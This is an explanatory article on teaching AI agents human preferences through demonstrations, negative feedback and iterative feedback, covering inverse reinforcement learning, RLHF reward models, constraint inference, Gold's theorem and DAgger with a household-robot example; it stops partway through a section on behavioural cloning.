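# Negative and iterative feedback in teaching AI agents human preferences

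## What are demonstrations, negative feedback and iterative feedback?

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, means teaching an AI agent a task by showing it how a person does it. An agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a robot arm, a program that plays a video game, or a language model composing an answer. People use demonstrations when they can do something well but cannot write down what doing it well consists of. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither was confident of stating the right weights for these aims.

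Recorded demonstrations of good behaviour include no explicit signal of what an agent should not do, and a fixed set of them cannot correct the mistakes it makes afterwards. Negative feedback provides the missing signal by marking some behaviour as unwanted. Iterative feedback is given in rounds, as people see what the agent does, so it can address those later mistakes. The two often occur together, since someone who watches a robot at work may well speak up only when something goes wrong, but either can occur without the other.

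### A robot, a cup and a rug

Suppose a household robot must carry a full cup from the front door to a table, and a rug lies directly between them. The owner wants the cup on the table and the rug dry.

The robot's situation at any moment, called its *state*, covers its position, what it is holding and what its camera picks up. In each state it takes an action, such as a step forward or a turn. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose that action. Abbeel and Ng define a policy as a mapping from each state to a probability for every action, which allows the choice to involve chance. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end. The straight walk across the rug is one trajectory, and the detour around it is another.

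A *reward function* scores behaviour by how much the person wants it. Abbeel and Ng build theirs from features, which are measurable facts about a state, and give each feature a weight. For the cup robot, the features might be "standing on the rug", "water on the rug" and "cup on the table", with negative weights on the two rug features and a positive weight on the table feature. A trajectory's score is the weighted sum of its features over all its steps, usually with later steps counting a little less.

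The policy and the reward function both describe the task, but if the owner moves the rug, a policy that amounts to "four steps, turn left, three steps" becomes useless, while the reward function still gives the right scores. Abbeel and Ng note that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But someone has to supply the reward function, and a reward that is easy to name in English (for driving, they suggest "our personal happiness") can be very hard to express in terms of anything a machine can measure.

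### Two ways to use a demonstration

Behavioural cloning treats demonstrations as examples with known answers. The owner steers the robot around the rug ten times, and the robot records each situation and the action the owner took in it. Supervised learning, which fits a function to such examples, then produces a policy that predicts the owner's action from the situation, without using a reward function. The crudest version is a lookup table, which Abbeel and Ng used as a baseline in a simulated 128 by 128 grid. Their "mimic the expert" program repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert before and acted at random everywhere else. Unlike a table, a neural network generalises from similar situations, but its output is a guess in a situation unlike any of the recorded ones.

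Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that scores highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main problem with this approach, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For instance, a function that scores every trajectory zero is consistent with anything the owner might do. Ng and Russell suggested preferring the function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones.

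Abbeel and Ng turned that idea into a procedure. It begins with a random policy. The program finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when no choice of weights leaves the expert more than a small margin ahead. This works because reward is a weighted sum of features, so a policy that matches the expert's average feature totals must also match the expert's score, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that the procedure ends after a bounded number of steps with performance close to the expert's, but they note that it may not find the expert's actual reward function.

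### Comparisons and the reward model

It is hard to demonstrate a backflip on a simulated robot that has many joints and a body unlike a human's, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method that relies on such judgments. The system showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picked the better clip, called them equally good, or declined to compare them. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to score each moment of behaviour so that preferred clips had higher totals. Meanwhile, the agent trained by reinforcement learning to raise its predicted score, and the person compared new clips of its behaviour.

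Reinforcement learning on such tasks takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score by hand. In the experiments with real people, human feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Developers of language models later adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using written answers instead of clips.

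### Sign and timing

Demonstrations and comparisons are two of many kinds of human feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions. Feedback can evaluate what the agent did or instruct it in what to do. It can be absolute, about one piece of behaviour, or relative, comparing one with another. It can concern behaviour that the person observed ("You made the carpet wet") or a hypothetical case ("If you are holding a mop, stay off the carpet"). In this scheme, a demonstration is instructive, absolute and hypothetical, and the owner can give one before the robot has moved.

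Two questions outside the nine dimensions organise what follows. The first concerns the signal's sign, which is negative if the signal marks some behaviour as unwanted. Examples include a punishment, a thumbs-down, a spoken "not on the rug" and a recording labelled "failure". (In control engineering, "negative feedback" instead means a loop that damps deviations.) Some signals carry both signs. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as an improved version of an imperfect trajectory, so a correction shows a better path and also marks the robot's own path as worse. A comparison likewise marks the losing clip as worse, but this is a weaker judgement than calling it bad, because both clips may be acceptable or both dreadful.

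Methods also differ in when the person gives the signal. The person can give all of it in one batch before training, or give it iteratively, in rounds, responding each time to what the agent did after the last round. Abbeel and Ng's method uses one round of feedback. Its algorithm loops many times, but on the same recordings, and the expert never sees the resulting policies. Christiano and colleagues' method is iterative because the clips show the agent's current behaviour.

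Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, here in the terms of the cup robot:

| | One batch, before training | In rounds, as the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | The owner steers the robot around the rug ten times. | The robot tries the trip, and the owner then shows the right action for the places it reached. |
| **Negative** | The owner hands over recordings of ten trips that ended in a spill, with the label "failure". | The owner presses a "bad" button whenever the robot touches the rug. |

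Standard behavioural cloning and Abbeel and Ng's method belong in the top left cell. The best-known method in the top right is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It runs the learned policy, collects the expert's choice of the best action in each situation the policy encountered, adds these choices to the training data and trains again. DAgger is iterative but has no explicit negative signal, because the expert never has to label the agent's own action as wrong.

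Fewer researchers have worked in the bottom left. *TW-CRL* (2025), which proposes a way to learn from successes and failures together, notes that work on some of the leading imitation methods often overlooks failed demonstrations. Grollman and Billard did learn from a person's failed attempts at a task in 2011, but according to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), someone first had to label the failures and sort them by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short. In 2016, Shiarlis and colleagues combined failures with successes. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), their method favours a policy whose features resemble those of the successful demonstrations and differ from those of the failed ones.

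Repeated punishment is the pure case of the bottom right, and repeated correction is similar but includes some positive content. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain et al., 2016), a robot arm proposed a trajectory, for example for moving a bowl of water, and the user could improve it by shifting a single bad waypoint. The improved trajectory only had to be a little better on average than the robot's proposal, not close to the best one. This is much easier for the user than giving a full demonstration on an arm with many joints.

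The distinction matters when weighing evidence. Suppose the cup robot spills less after a week of negative feedback. The improvement may have come from the feedback being negative, or from the owner responding to the robot's actual mistakes. In the second case, a week of new demonstrations at the points where the robot went wrong might have worked as well. An experiment that changes both the sign and the timing of feedback at once cannot show which explanation is right.

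### The choice model

To learn a reward function from signals as unlike each other as a demonstration and a press of the off switch, the agent needs some account of how the signal depends on what the person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose reading every signal as a choice. The person had certain alternatives, the *option set*, and picked one of them, more or less sensibly. The probability of choosing option c is

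P(c) = exp(b × R(c)) / Σ exp(b × R(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the option set, including c itself.

R(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for. In a comparison, each option is already a trajectory, but the agent has to translate a button press into one. If the owner switches the robot off on its way to the rug, "off" stands for staying put for the rest of the available time and "leave it on" stands for carrying on across the rug. The agent then interprets the press to mean that the owner prefers the robot to stay put. Jeon and colleagues call this translation "grounding".

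The exponential makes better options more likely without making them certain, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The number b (β in many papers) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the detour scores 2 and the walk across the rug scores 1, the person picks the detour 50% of the time when b is 0, 73% when b is 1, and 95% when b is 3. If b were infinite, the person would never err, and each choice would be a hard constraint that no other option in the set scores higher. Only the difference in reward matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same percentages. Christiano and colleagues, who use the two-option form of the model, compare it to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

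The agent uses the formula to infer the reward function from the person's choice. It calculates how probable the choice would have been under each of a range of candidate reward functions, and shifts its belief towards those that made the choice likely. What it learns depends on the option set as well as the choice. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world much like the owner's room, in which the unknown reward has three weights, for staying off the rug, for keeping it clean and for reaching the goal. A comparison between a path over the rug and a path around it rules out every reward function that favours the rug. It gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. In the formalism, the option set for a demonstration is every trajectory the person could have shown, so a demonstration can be evidence against behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Because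 the same formula covers every kind of signal, an agent can also use it to combine several kinds.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the option set unstated is a risk. Suppose the owner steered the robot over the rug because a chair blocked the way around. If the robot assumed the detour was available, it would conclude that the owner likes it to cross the rug.

The formula also idealises people, and researchers have modified it in several ways. It predicts that mistakes disappear as the gap in reward widens. Christiano and colleagues thought that human raters keep making some errors however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers purely at random. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a deeper objection. To choose exactly as the formula predicts, a person would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly and make errors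 only when choosing between them, but real people also misjudge the options themselves.

People also misjudge options in consistent directions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a record of political activism. Most then judged it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, although the first cannot be more probable than the second. No value of b can represent this, because with two options the formula never gives the worse one more than half of the choices, and here most people chose the worse one.

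Developers usually fix b at one value for all people and all questions. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each comparison, lowering it where a language model classified the person's choice as probably the result of a cognitive bias. Models trained this way preferred biased answers less often. But the biased people in the experiment were simulated, and by default their labels favoured the biased answer three times in four, so the result shows that the method can discount a bias that experimenters planted. A low b only reduces the weight the agent gives to a choice, without indicating what the person would have chosen on reflection.

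## Why can't a demonstration say "do not do this"?

In ten recordings, the owner steers the cup robot around the rug. The robot never crosses the rug, but it also never goes through the kitchen, holds the cup at ceiling height, or rolls up the rug first. The owner objects only to crossing the rug. The kitchen route would be fine but pointless, the arm may not reach the ceiling, and rolling up the rug may never have occurred to her. All four acts are equally absent from the recordings, so the robot can't tell from them alone which one to avoid.

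The robot can still treat the fact that the owner never crossed the rug in the recordings as evidence, if it assumes that the owner could have crossed it and preferred not to. The strength of that evidence depends on assumptions that the robot cannot confirm from the recordings.

### What behavioural cloning does with a missing action

Behavioural cloning usually trains a policy by minimising the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recorded steps, where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to the owner's action a in situation s. The probabilities in each situation add up to one, so raising the probability of the owner's action leaves less for the others. In this limited sense, cloning discourages actions the owner did not take.

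But the loss does not depend on how bad the alternatives are. Suppose the owner turned left at a certain corner, and the trained policy turns left there with probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 could all go to stepping right, onto bare floor, or all to stepping forward, onto the rug. The loss term for that step is −log 0.9, about 0.105, in both cases, so training does not favor the harmless mistake over the harmful one.

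The training loss has no term for a situation the owner never recorded. For example, if no recording shows the robot standing in the middle of the rug after a slip, the loss is the same whether the policy would then walk off carefully or tip out the water. The robot's own small errors can carry it into such situations, so the gap is more serious once it starts to act.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

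Inverse reinforcement learning seems better suited, because a penalty for water on the rug would apply in the middle of the rug too. It suffers from the ambiguity that Ng and Russell identified, though some of that ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that rescaling a reward function leaves behaviour unchanged, so a robot that doubles every reward will still act correctly. The paper also describes a more troublesome case, in which the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that differ by more than scale. If the clear floor is already the shortest way to the table, the owner will take it whether or not she minds about the rug. If someone then moves the sofa so that the shortest way crosses the rug, the best route will differ between the two reward functions.

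More recordings from the same room do not help with this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines how much of the reward an agent can identify at best. It gives the person a fixed background reward, which in the owner's case would include her feelings about the rug, and each task adds another reward. Two background rewards produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. So an owner who minds about the rug and one who does not must behave differently in some room, though perhaps not in this one.

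Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows a person's policy in two sufficiently different environments can recover the reward up to a constant, assuming the person chooses actions much as the choice model describes. The same holds if the observer knows the policy under two different discount factors, which set how heavily later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The owner could therefore demonstrate in a second room where the rug blocks the short route. But she would have to realise that the robot is unsure about the rug, and the theorem assumes the observer knows her whole policy, which ten recordings only sample.

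### The rug in numbers

We can use the choice model to calculate how much a robot learns from one demonstration. Suppose there are three routes from the door to the table. Route A runs over clear floor, route B is just as short but crosses the rug, and route C is a long detour. The robot considers two reward functions, one for a harmless rug and one for a forbidden rug, and gives each a probability of one half. The owner demonstrates A, and her reliability, b, is 1.

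| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Probability that she picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug harmless | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.47 |
| Rug forbidden | 0 | −5 | −2 | 0.88 |

The first probability is exp(0) divided by exp(0) + exp(0) + exp(−2), or 1/2.14. The second is 1/1.14, because exp(−5) adds almost nothing to the sum. The demonstration is therefore 1.87 times as likely if the rug is forbidden, and the robot's belief that it is forbidden rises from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.47), about 0.65.

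That is a weak "no", and a more reliable owner would hardly strengthen it. If the rug were harmless, A and B would be equally good and even an owner who never errs would pick A half the time, so a single demonstration of A cannot raise the belief past two thirds. If each trip were an independent choice, five demonstrations of A would raise the belief to 0.96. But an owner who always walks the same way out of habit is not choosing independently, and a robot that assumes she is will become too confident.

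If the robot leaves route B out of the option set, perhaps because it assumes that nobody walks on rugs, the probability of A becomes 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, under both reward functions. The robot's belief then stays at 0.5, however many more demonstrations it sees. So the demonstration implied "no" only because the robot assumed the owner could have taken B and chose not to.

The same assumption can lead a robot to infer prohibitions that don't exist. If it counts every possible trajectory as an option, as Jeon and colleagues do, its options will include rolling up the rug. The robot will treat the owner's never doing this as mild evidence that she dislikes it, when she has never thought of it.

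The effect is more drastic when the agent looks for the single best-fitting reward function instead of spreading its belief over several. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the standard method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The method adjusts each feature's weight by the amount of that feature in the demonstrations minus the amount that the current weights predict. If the current weights put no penalty on crossing the rug, they predict a crossing on 47% of trips. The recordings contain none, so the weight on crossing the rug goes down. It keeps going down as long as the model gives a crossing any probability, so the best-fitting penalty is infinite unless something else limits the weights. The same happens to any other feature that appears on some available route but in no demonstration, so the agent ends up treating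 what it was not shown as forbidden.

### Reading a prohibition off a detour

Some missing acts are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose furniture blocks route A and the owner takes the long detour C, although route B, which crosses the rug, was open. She would do this only 12% of the time if the rug were harmless, but 95% of the time if it were forbidden. Seeing this one trip raises the robot's belief that the rug is forbidden from 0.5 to 0.89.

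Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this kind of reasoning. It requires a nominal model, which describes the environment and the task without the prohibitions, including the reward that the person is pursuing. The method then looks for constraints, meaning states, actions or features that the person must avoid altogether. It works as follows:

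1. Calculate how likely each trajectory would be if there were no constraints beyond those already found.
2. For each candidate constraint, add up the probability of all the trajectories that it would rule out.
3. Discard any candidate that would rule out one of the demonstrations.
4. Adopt the remaining candidate with the largest total, and start again. Stop when a further constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour.

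The reward is known, so a demonstrated trajectory has the same score whatever the constraints are. A constraint can make the demonstrations more probable only by ruling out other trajectories, and the increase is larger when those trajectories were likely. In the rug example, B accounts for 47% of the probability when A is open and 88% when A is blocked, so the absence of B from the demonstrations is stronger evidence of a constraint when A is blocked.

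By the same arithmetic, a demonstration reveals little about a ban on something the demonstrator would rarely do anyway. If the rug lay in a far corner, so that crossing it scored −4 even when harmless, the owner would cross it on fewer than 2% of trips. Her not crossing it would leave the robot's belief at 0.504. Scobee and Sastry found this problem in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where agents travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. One of the true constraints banned diagonal moves up and to the left. Agents would hardly ever make such a move on that trip, so 100 demonstrations did not reveal the ban. A robot that later had an errand in the top left corner would learn about the ban only by breaking it.

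The opposite error is to infer too many constraints. Scobee and Sastry show that if the method may forbid any combination of states and actions, the constraints that best fit the demonstrations always forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. They avoid this by adding constraints one at a time and stopping early. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the inferred constraints matched the demonstrations closely, but many of them were false.

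Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned the walkers' ordinary reward from recordings without the obstacle, then used the method to infer what had changed. It found an obstacle in the middle of the space and marked enough of it that a walker would be unlikely to enter the rest. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle. The result is respectable, but the conditions were favorable because the researchers had recordings of the same task with and without the obstacle. Few people who want to teach a robot a constraint have demonstrations of the task without that constraint.

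Most later methods still assume that the reward is known. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different mixtures of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, so researchers generally assume that the reward is observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains what the reward does not. Suppose the owner takes the long way because she likes the view from the window. An agent that thinks she cares only about distance will wrongly infer that the shorter way is forbidden.

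The demonstrations also have to be free of violations. Scobee and Sastry's method discards a constraint if even one demonstration breaks it, so a single careless step onto the rug in a hundred trips would remove the rug from the list. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes the approach as assuming valid demonstrations and known rewards. In effect, someone must sort the good trips from the bad ones beforehand, which is itself a form of negative feedback.

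Even a correctly inferred constraint may not be a prohibition. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car whose nominal model allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The real car never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s², because its engine is too weak. The method treats both as the same kind of constraint, which does no harm when predicting that car's behavior. But a robot with a stronger motor than its teacher's is still bound by the legal limit and not by the mechanical one, and it can't learn from the demonstrations which limit is which.

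### Demonstrating in order to teach

So far the owner has just carried cups while the robot watched, but people behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook handling raw chicken. When teaching a novice, the cook makes sure the novice sees the hand-washing afterwards, which signals that raw meat should not touch the other ingredients.

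Their model starts with an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task and who updates a belief about the reward accordingly. The teacher anticipates this and picks the trajectory that will lead the observer to the right reward R. The probability of showing trajectory j is proportional to

P(R | j)^α,

where P(R | j) is the observer's belief in the true reward after seeing j, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours the most informative trajectories.

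In the first of two experiments, online participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some were told to collect rewards, and others to show a partner where the reward was. Reaching the goal was enough to show the reward's location, but the participants who were showing a partner still chose paths that ruled out the other goals sooner. On the trials where this was possible, they took such a path 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only collecting rewards.

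In the second experiment, demonstrations came closer to expressing a prohibition. Sixty people (two later excluded for missing data) crossed a grid on which orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty. White tiles were always safe. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were teaching walked through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. The teachers revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A teacher who crosses many orange and purple tiles but never steps on cyan strongly hints that cyan is unsafe.

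Ho and colleagues then fed the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that did not model teaching. It recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' paths than from the others. The researchers had made the task easier by ruling out positive weights for the tile colours, so the algorithm only had to work out which colours were bad and how bad.

An agent that knows it is being taught can learn even more. The robot can apply the model to the three routes and reason that a teacher with a harmless rug would probably have walked across it, because no other route would show so clearly that the rug is harmless. With α at 1, the robot's belief in "forbidden" after a demonstration of A is then 0.71 instead of 0.65. With α at 4, which describes a very deliberate teacher, it is 0.97.

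Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, compare this to ordinary conversation. If a friend says "I ate some of the pizza", that could be true even if he ate all of it, but the listener infers that some is left because a helpful friend who had finished it would have said so. The inference fails if the friend was not trying to be informative. Similarly, if the owner was just carrying a cup and the robot took her for a very deliberate teacher, it would be 97% sure when the evidence supports only 65%. *Communication in Action* allows for an observer who is unsure whether the demonstrator means to communicate, which is the safer assumption for a household robot.

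Teaching also depends on the teacher's guess about what the learner might get wrong. The owner can exaggerate her detour around the rug only if it has occurred to her that the robot might cross it. She may then find it easier to say "not on the rug", which is quicker than demonstrating but works only if the robot can tell which object is the rug. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that demonstrations were less likely than language to convey nuanced information, but that language lost more of its effectiveness when teacher and learner perceived the scene differently.

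### Gold's theorem

Language researchers have long argued about a similar problem. Many think children hear plenty of grammatical sentences but get little information about which sentences are ungrammatical. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about learning under those conditions, which Johnson (2004) explains clearly in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*.

Here, a language is a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from the target language, in any order and with any repeats, as long as every sentence in the language appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. To learn a class of languages, it must succeed on every language in the class, however the sentences are ordered.

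Suppose the sentences of a language are numbers. The first language contains only 1, the second contains 1 and 2, the third contains 1, 2 and 3, and so on without end. One more language contains every positive whole number. Gold's theorem implies that no learner can learn this class of languages from positive examples. A teacher can repeat 1 until the learner guesses the first language, which it must eventually do or fail on that language. The teacher then includes 2 until the learner guesses the second language, and continues in this way. Every number eventually appears, so the sequence is a fair presentation of the infinite language, but the learner keeps changing its guess. If the learner instead settles on the infinite language at some point, the teacher can stop adding new numbers, and the learner is wrong about a finite language.

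A negative example solves this problem. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes Gold's method, in which the learner guesses the infinite language until it sees a negative example, then chooses among the finite ones. Once told that 12 is not in the language, the learner can permanently rule out "every whole number" and guess the smallest language that contains all the positive examples so far.

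Learning is impossible here because the candidate languages are nested inside one another, not because there are too many of them. As Johnson notes, an infinite class of languages is trivially learnable if no two of them share a sentence. But when one language contains another, a learner that wrongly guesses the larger one will never meet a positive example that contradicts it. Likewise, every route that is acceptable when the rug is forbidden is also acceptable when it is harmless, so no acceptable trip can refute "harmless".

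### Generating without identifying

Interest in Gold's model has revived because language models also train largely on examples of what people did write. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, asked for less than Gold did. Their learner does not have to identify the language. It only has to reach a point after which everything it produces is a new and valid sentence. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) calls the answer strikingly different from Gold's, since this is possible for every countable family of languages. (The languages themselves must be infinite, or the learner would run out of new sentences.)

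An agent can therefore behave acceptably without knowing every rule. It can keep to a safe part of what is permitted without ever finding the boundary, though its repertoire will be narrow. Researchers have since studied generation "with breadth", which requires the output to cover more of the language, and found it harder than plain generation and in some cases as hard as identification.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) treat the true statements as the target language and study whether a detector can work out if a language model ever produces a statement outside it. The detector can check whether the model would produce any given statement. They prove that when the detector is given only true statements as examples, detection is possible for exactly those collections of languages that a learner could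 identify in Gold's sense, and few collections qualify. Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector is given every statement labelled true or false.

The proof of the positive result is short. The detector reports that the model does not hallucinate, and changes its answer only when it receives a statement labelled false that the model would produce. If the model produces falsehoods, one of them will eventually appear with its label, and the detector will be right from then on.

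Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, but the support is loose. The labels must be correct and must eventually cover every possible statement. There is no limit on how long this takes, and the detector can never certify that a model is free of hallucinations, because the next label might change its answer. Karbasi and colleagues list as open questions how many negative examples are needed and what effect wrong labels have. The theorem shows that labelled errors contain information that true statements lack, but not that a practical amount of labelling is enough. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) continues this line of work, drawing on recent papers about safe generation and about generation with noise and feedback.

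### How far the analogy with preferences holds

Gold's theorem and the rug example both show that when one hypothesis permits everything another does and more, examples of acceptable behaviour alone cannot rule out the more permissive one, but a single reliable "not that" can.

Gold's theorem and constraint inference differ in what they assume about missing examples. Some critics of the theorem have suggested that a child could notice when an expected sentence never appears. Johnson answers that this does not get around the theorem, which covers every possible learner, including those that notice gaps. Constraint inference also works by noticing gaps, but it can succeed because it assumes a known link between what the owner wants and how often she will do each thing. Gold's model leaves out this link and lets the examples come in any order, so an adversary can withhold a permitted sentence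 indefinitely. Random examples are not enough by themselves to change this, since Karbasi and colleagues report that their results also hold for randomly generated data. The robot can learn from the owner not crossing the rug only because it can predict that a person who did not mind the rug would have crossed it on 47% of trips.

In another respect, Gold's learner has an easier task than the robot, because it will eventually see every permitted sentence. With the same guarantee, a robot choosing between "rug forbidden" and "rug allowed" could assume the rug was forbidden until it saw someone cross it, and it would end up right in either case. But owners don't demonstrate everything they would allow, so a robot that followed this strategy might avoid a harmless rug forever.

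The theorem's standard of success also differs from the one that matters in practice. Johnson objects to applying the theorem to children mainly because it requires success under every possible order of examples, however bizarre, but sets no deadline. Real children learn under ordinary conditions and have a few years to do it. Similarly, a robot's owner would be satisfied with acceptable behaviour in ordinary rooms by the end of the week. That may still be possible when a proof shows that learning fails in the worst case, but a guarantee of success in the limit isn't enough to ensure it.

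Finally, preferences come in degrees, whereas a sentence is either in a language or not. The owner would probably accept a damp corner of the rug to save the cup from smashing. Even if she says a clear "no" after a crossing, the robot still has to work out whether she objected to the route, the speed or the overfilled cup, and how much each matters to her.

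## Why is one round of teaching not enough?

Even if the owner's ten recordings settled every question about the rug, the cup robot could still end up on it. She made the recordings before the robot had driven itself, so they cover only the places where she steered it. When the robot drives itself, its own actions determine where it goes, so a slight steering error can take it somewhere she never went.

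Reward models have a similar weakness. A reward model learns from people's judgements of behaviour. Reinforcement learning then uses the model to find behaviour that scores higher, which may be unlike anything people judged. In both cases the agent meets situations that differ from those in the training data, a mismatch called distribution shift.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the cloned policy takes a wrong action with probability e at each step of the owner's usual routes, and a trip lasts T steps. If one mistake didn't lead to others, the robot would average Te mistakes per trip. But its first mistake may take it somewhere its training data doesn't cover, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then means T mistakes in total, a first mistake at step 2 means T − 1, and so on. The expected total is roughly e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about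 T²e/2.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the robot would take one wrong step per trip if its mistakes were isolated. In the worst case, the rough sum gives 50 wrong steps and an exact count gives 37. The exact count is lower because a trip can go wrong for the first time only once. The quadratic growth is easier to see with a smaller error rate. If e is 0.001, the robot gets 4.9 steps wrong on a trip of 100 steps and 18.8 on a trip of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of wrong steps.

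Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how much worse a cloned policy can do than the expert. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, a cloned policy with error rate e on the expert's states accumulates at most T²e more penalty than the expert over T steps. For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is the largest total penalty possible in 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing. They cite problems in which the penalty does grow with the square of T, so nobody can improve the bound in general.

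The bound can be much lower for a policy that has error rate e in the states it reaches itself. Its extra cost is at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the trip if the expert takes over right after it. If the owner could always steer the robot back within a step or so, u would be about 1, and the bound would be about 1 instead of 100. If one wrong action can smash the cup, u may be as large as T, which would make the bound no better than before.

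Using the same e in both bounds is slightly unfair to cloning, because it is harder to get only 1% of actions wrong in all the places a clumsy robot might reach than along the owner's usual route.

### DAgger

A policy needs training on the right actions for the states it reaches itself, but nobody knows which states those are until the policy runs. DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues proposed, therefore collects these actions over several rounds. It trains the first policy on ordinary demonstrations. In each later round, it runs the latest policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy reached, and retrains on all the data so far. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

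In the first round, the cup robot might drift onto the edge of the rug, and the owner would give "back and to the left" as the correct action for that spot. In the next round, it might recover from the edge but stop too close to the table, so she would give an action for that spot too. Because the program keeps the old data, the new policy has to handle both situations.

Ross and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies has an error rate, in the states it visits itself, close to the lowest any single policy could achieve on the combined data. The proof assumes enough trips per round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to T. The expert can also drive part of the time in early rounds, since a bad early policy may reach states that later policies will never visit.

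One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space so that a badly steered kart falls off. A simple linear controller learned to copy a human's steering from a shrunken image of the screen. With ordinary cloning, more laps from the human did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and did not teach the controller how to recover. With DAgger, which used one lap (about 1,000 data points) per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

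In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from well back, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the planner then supplied the right actions for those moments, and later policies learned to get free.

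The gain was much smaller in a third test, where the model read handwritten words letter by letter and used its guess at one letter as a clue to the next. Ordinary training reached 83.6% accuracy per character and DAgger reached 85.5%. A wrong guess in this task changes only a small part of the next input, so there was less distribution shift to correct.

DAgger uses no negative feedback, so the improvement in these tests came from the timing of the feedback. For the same reason, DAgger treats harmless and harmful mistakes alike, as ordinary cloning does. It also demands a lot of the expert, who must specify the right actions for a machine they aren't controlling, although some systems let the expert take over instead.

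### When one batch is enough

The T² bound is a worst case and depends partly on how the analysis measures error. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reanalysed cloning with the log loss, the sum of −log π(a|s) introduced earlier. This is also the usual loss for training language models to predict text.

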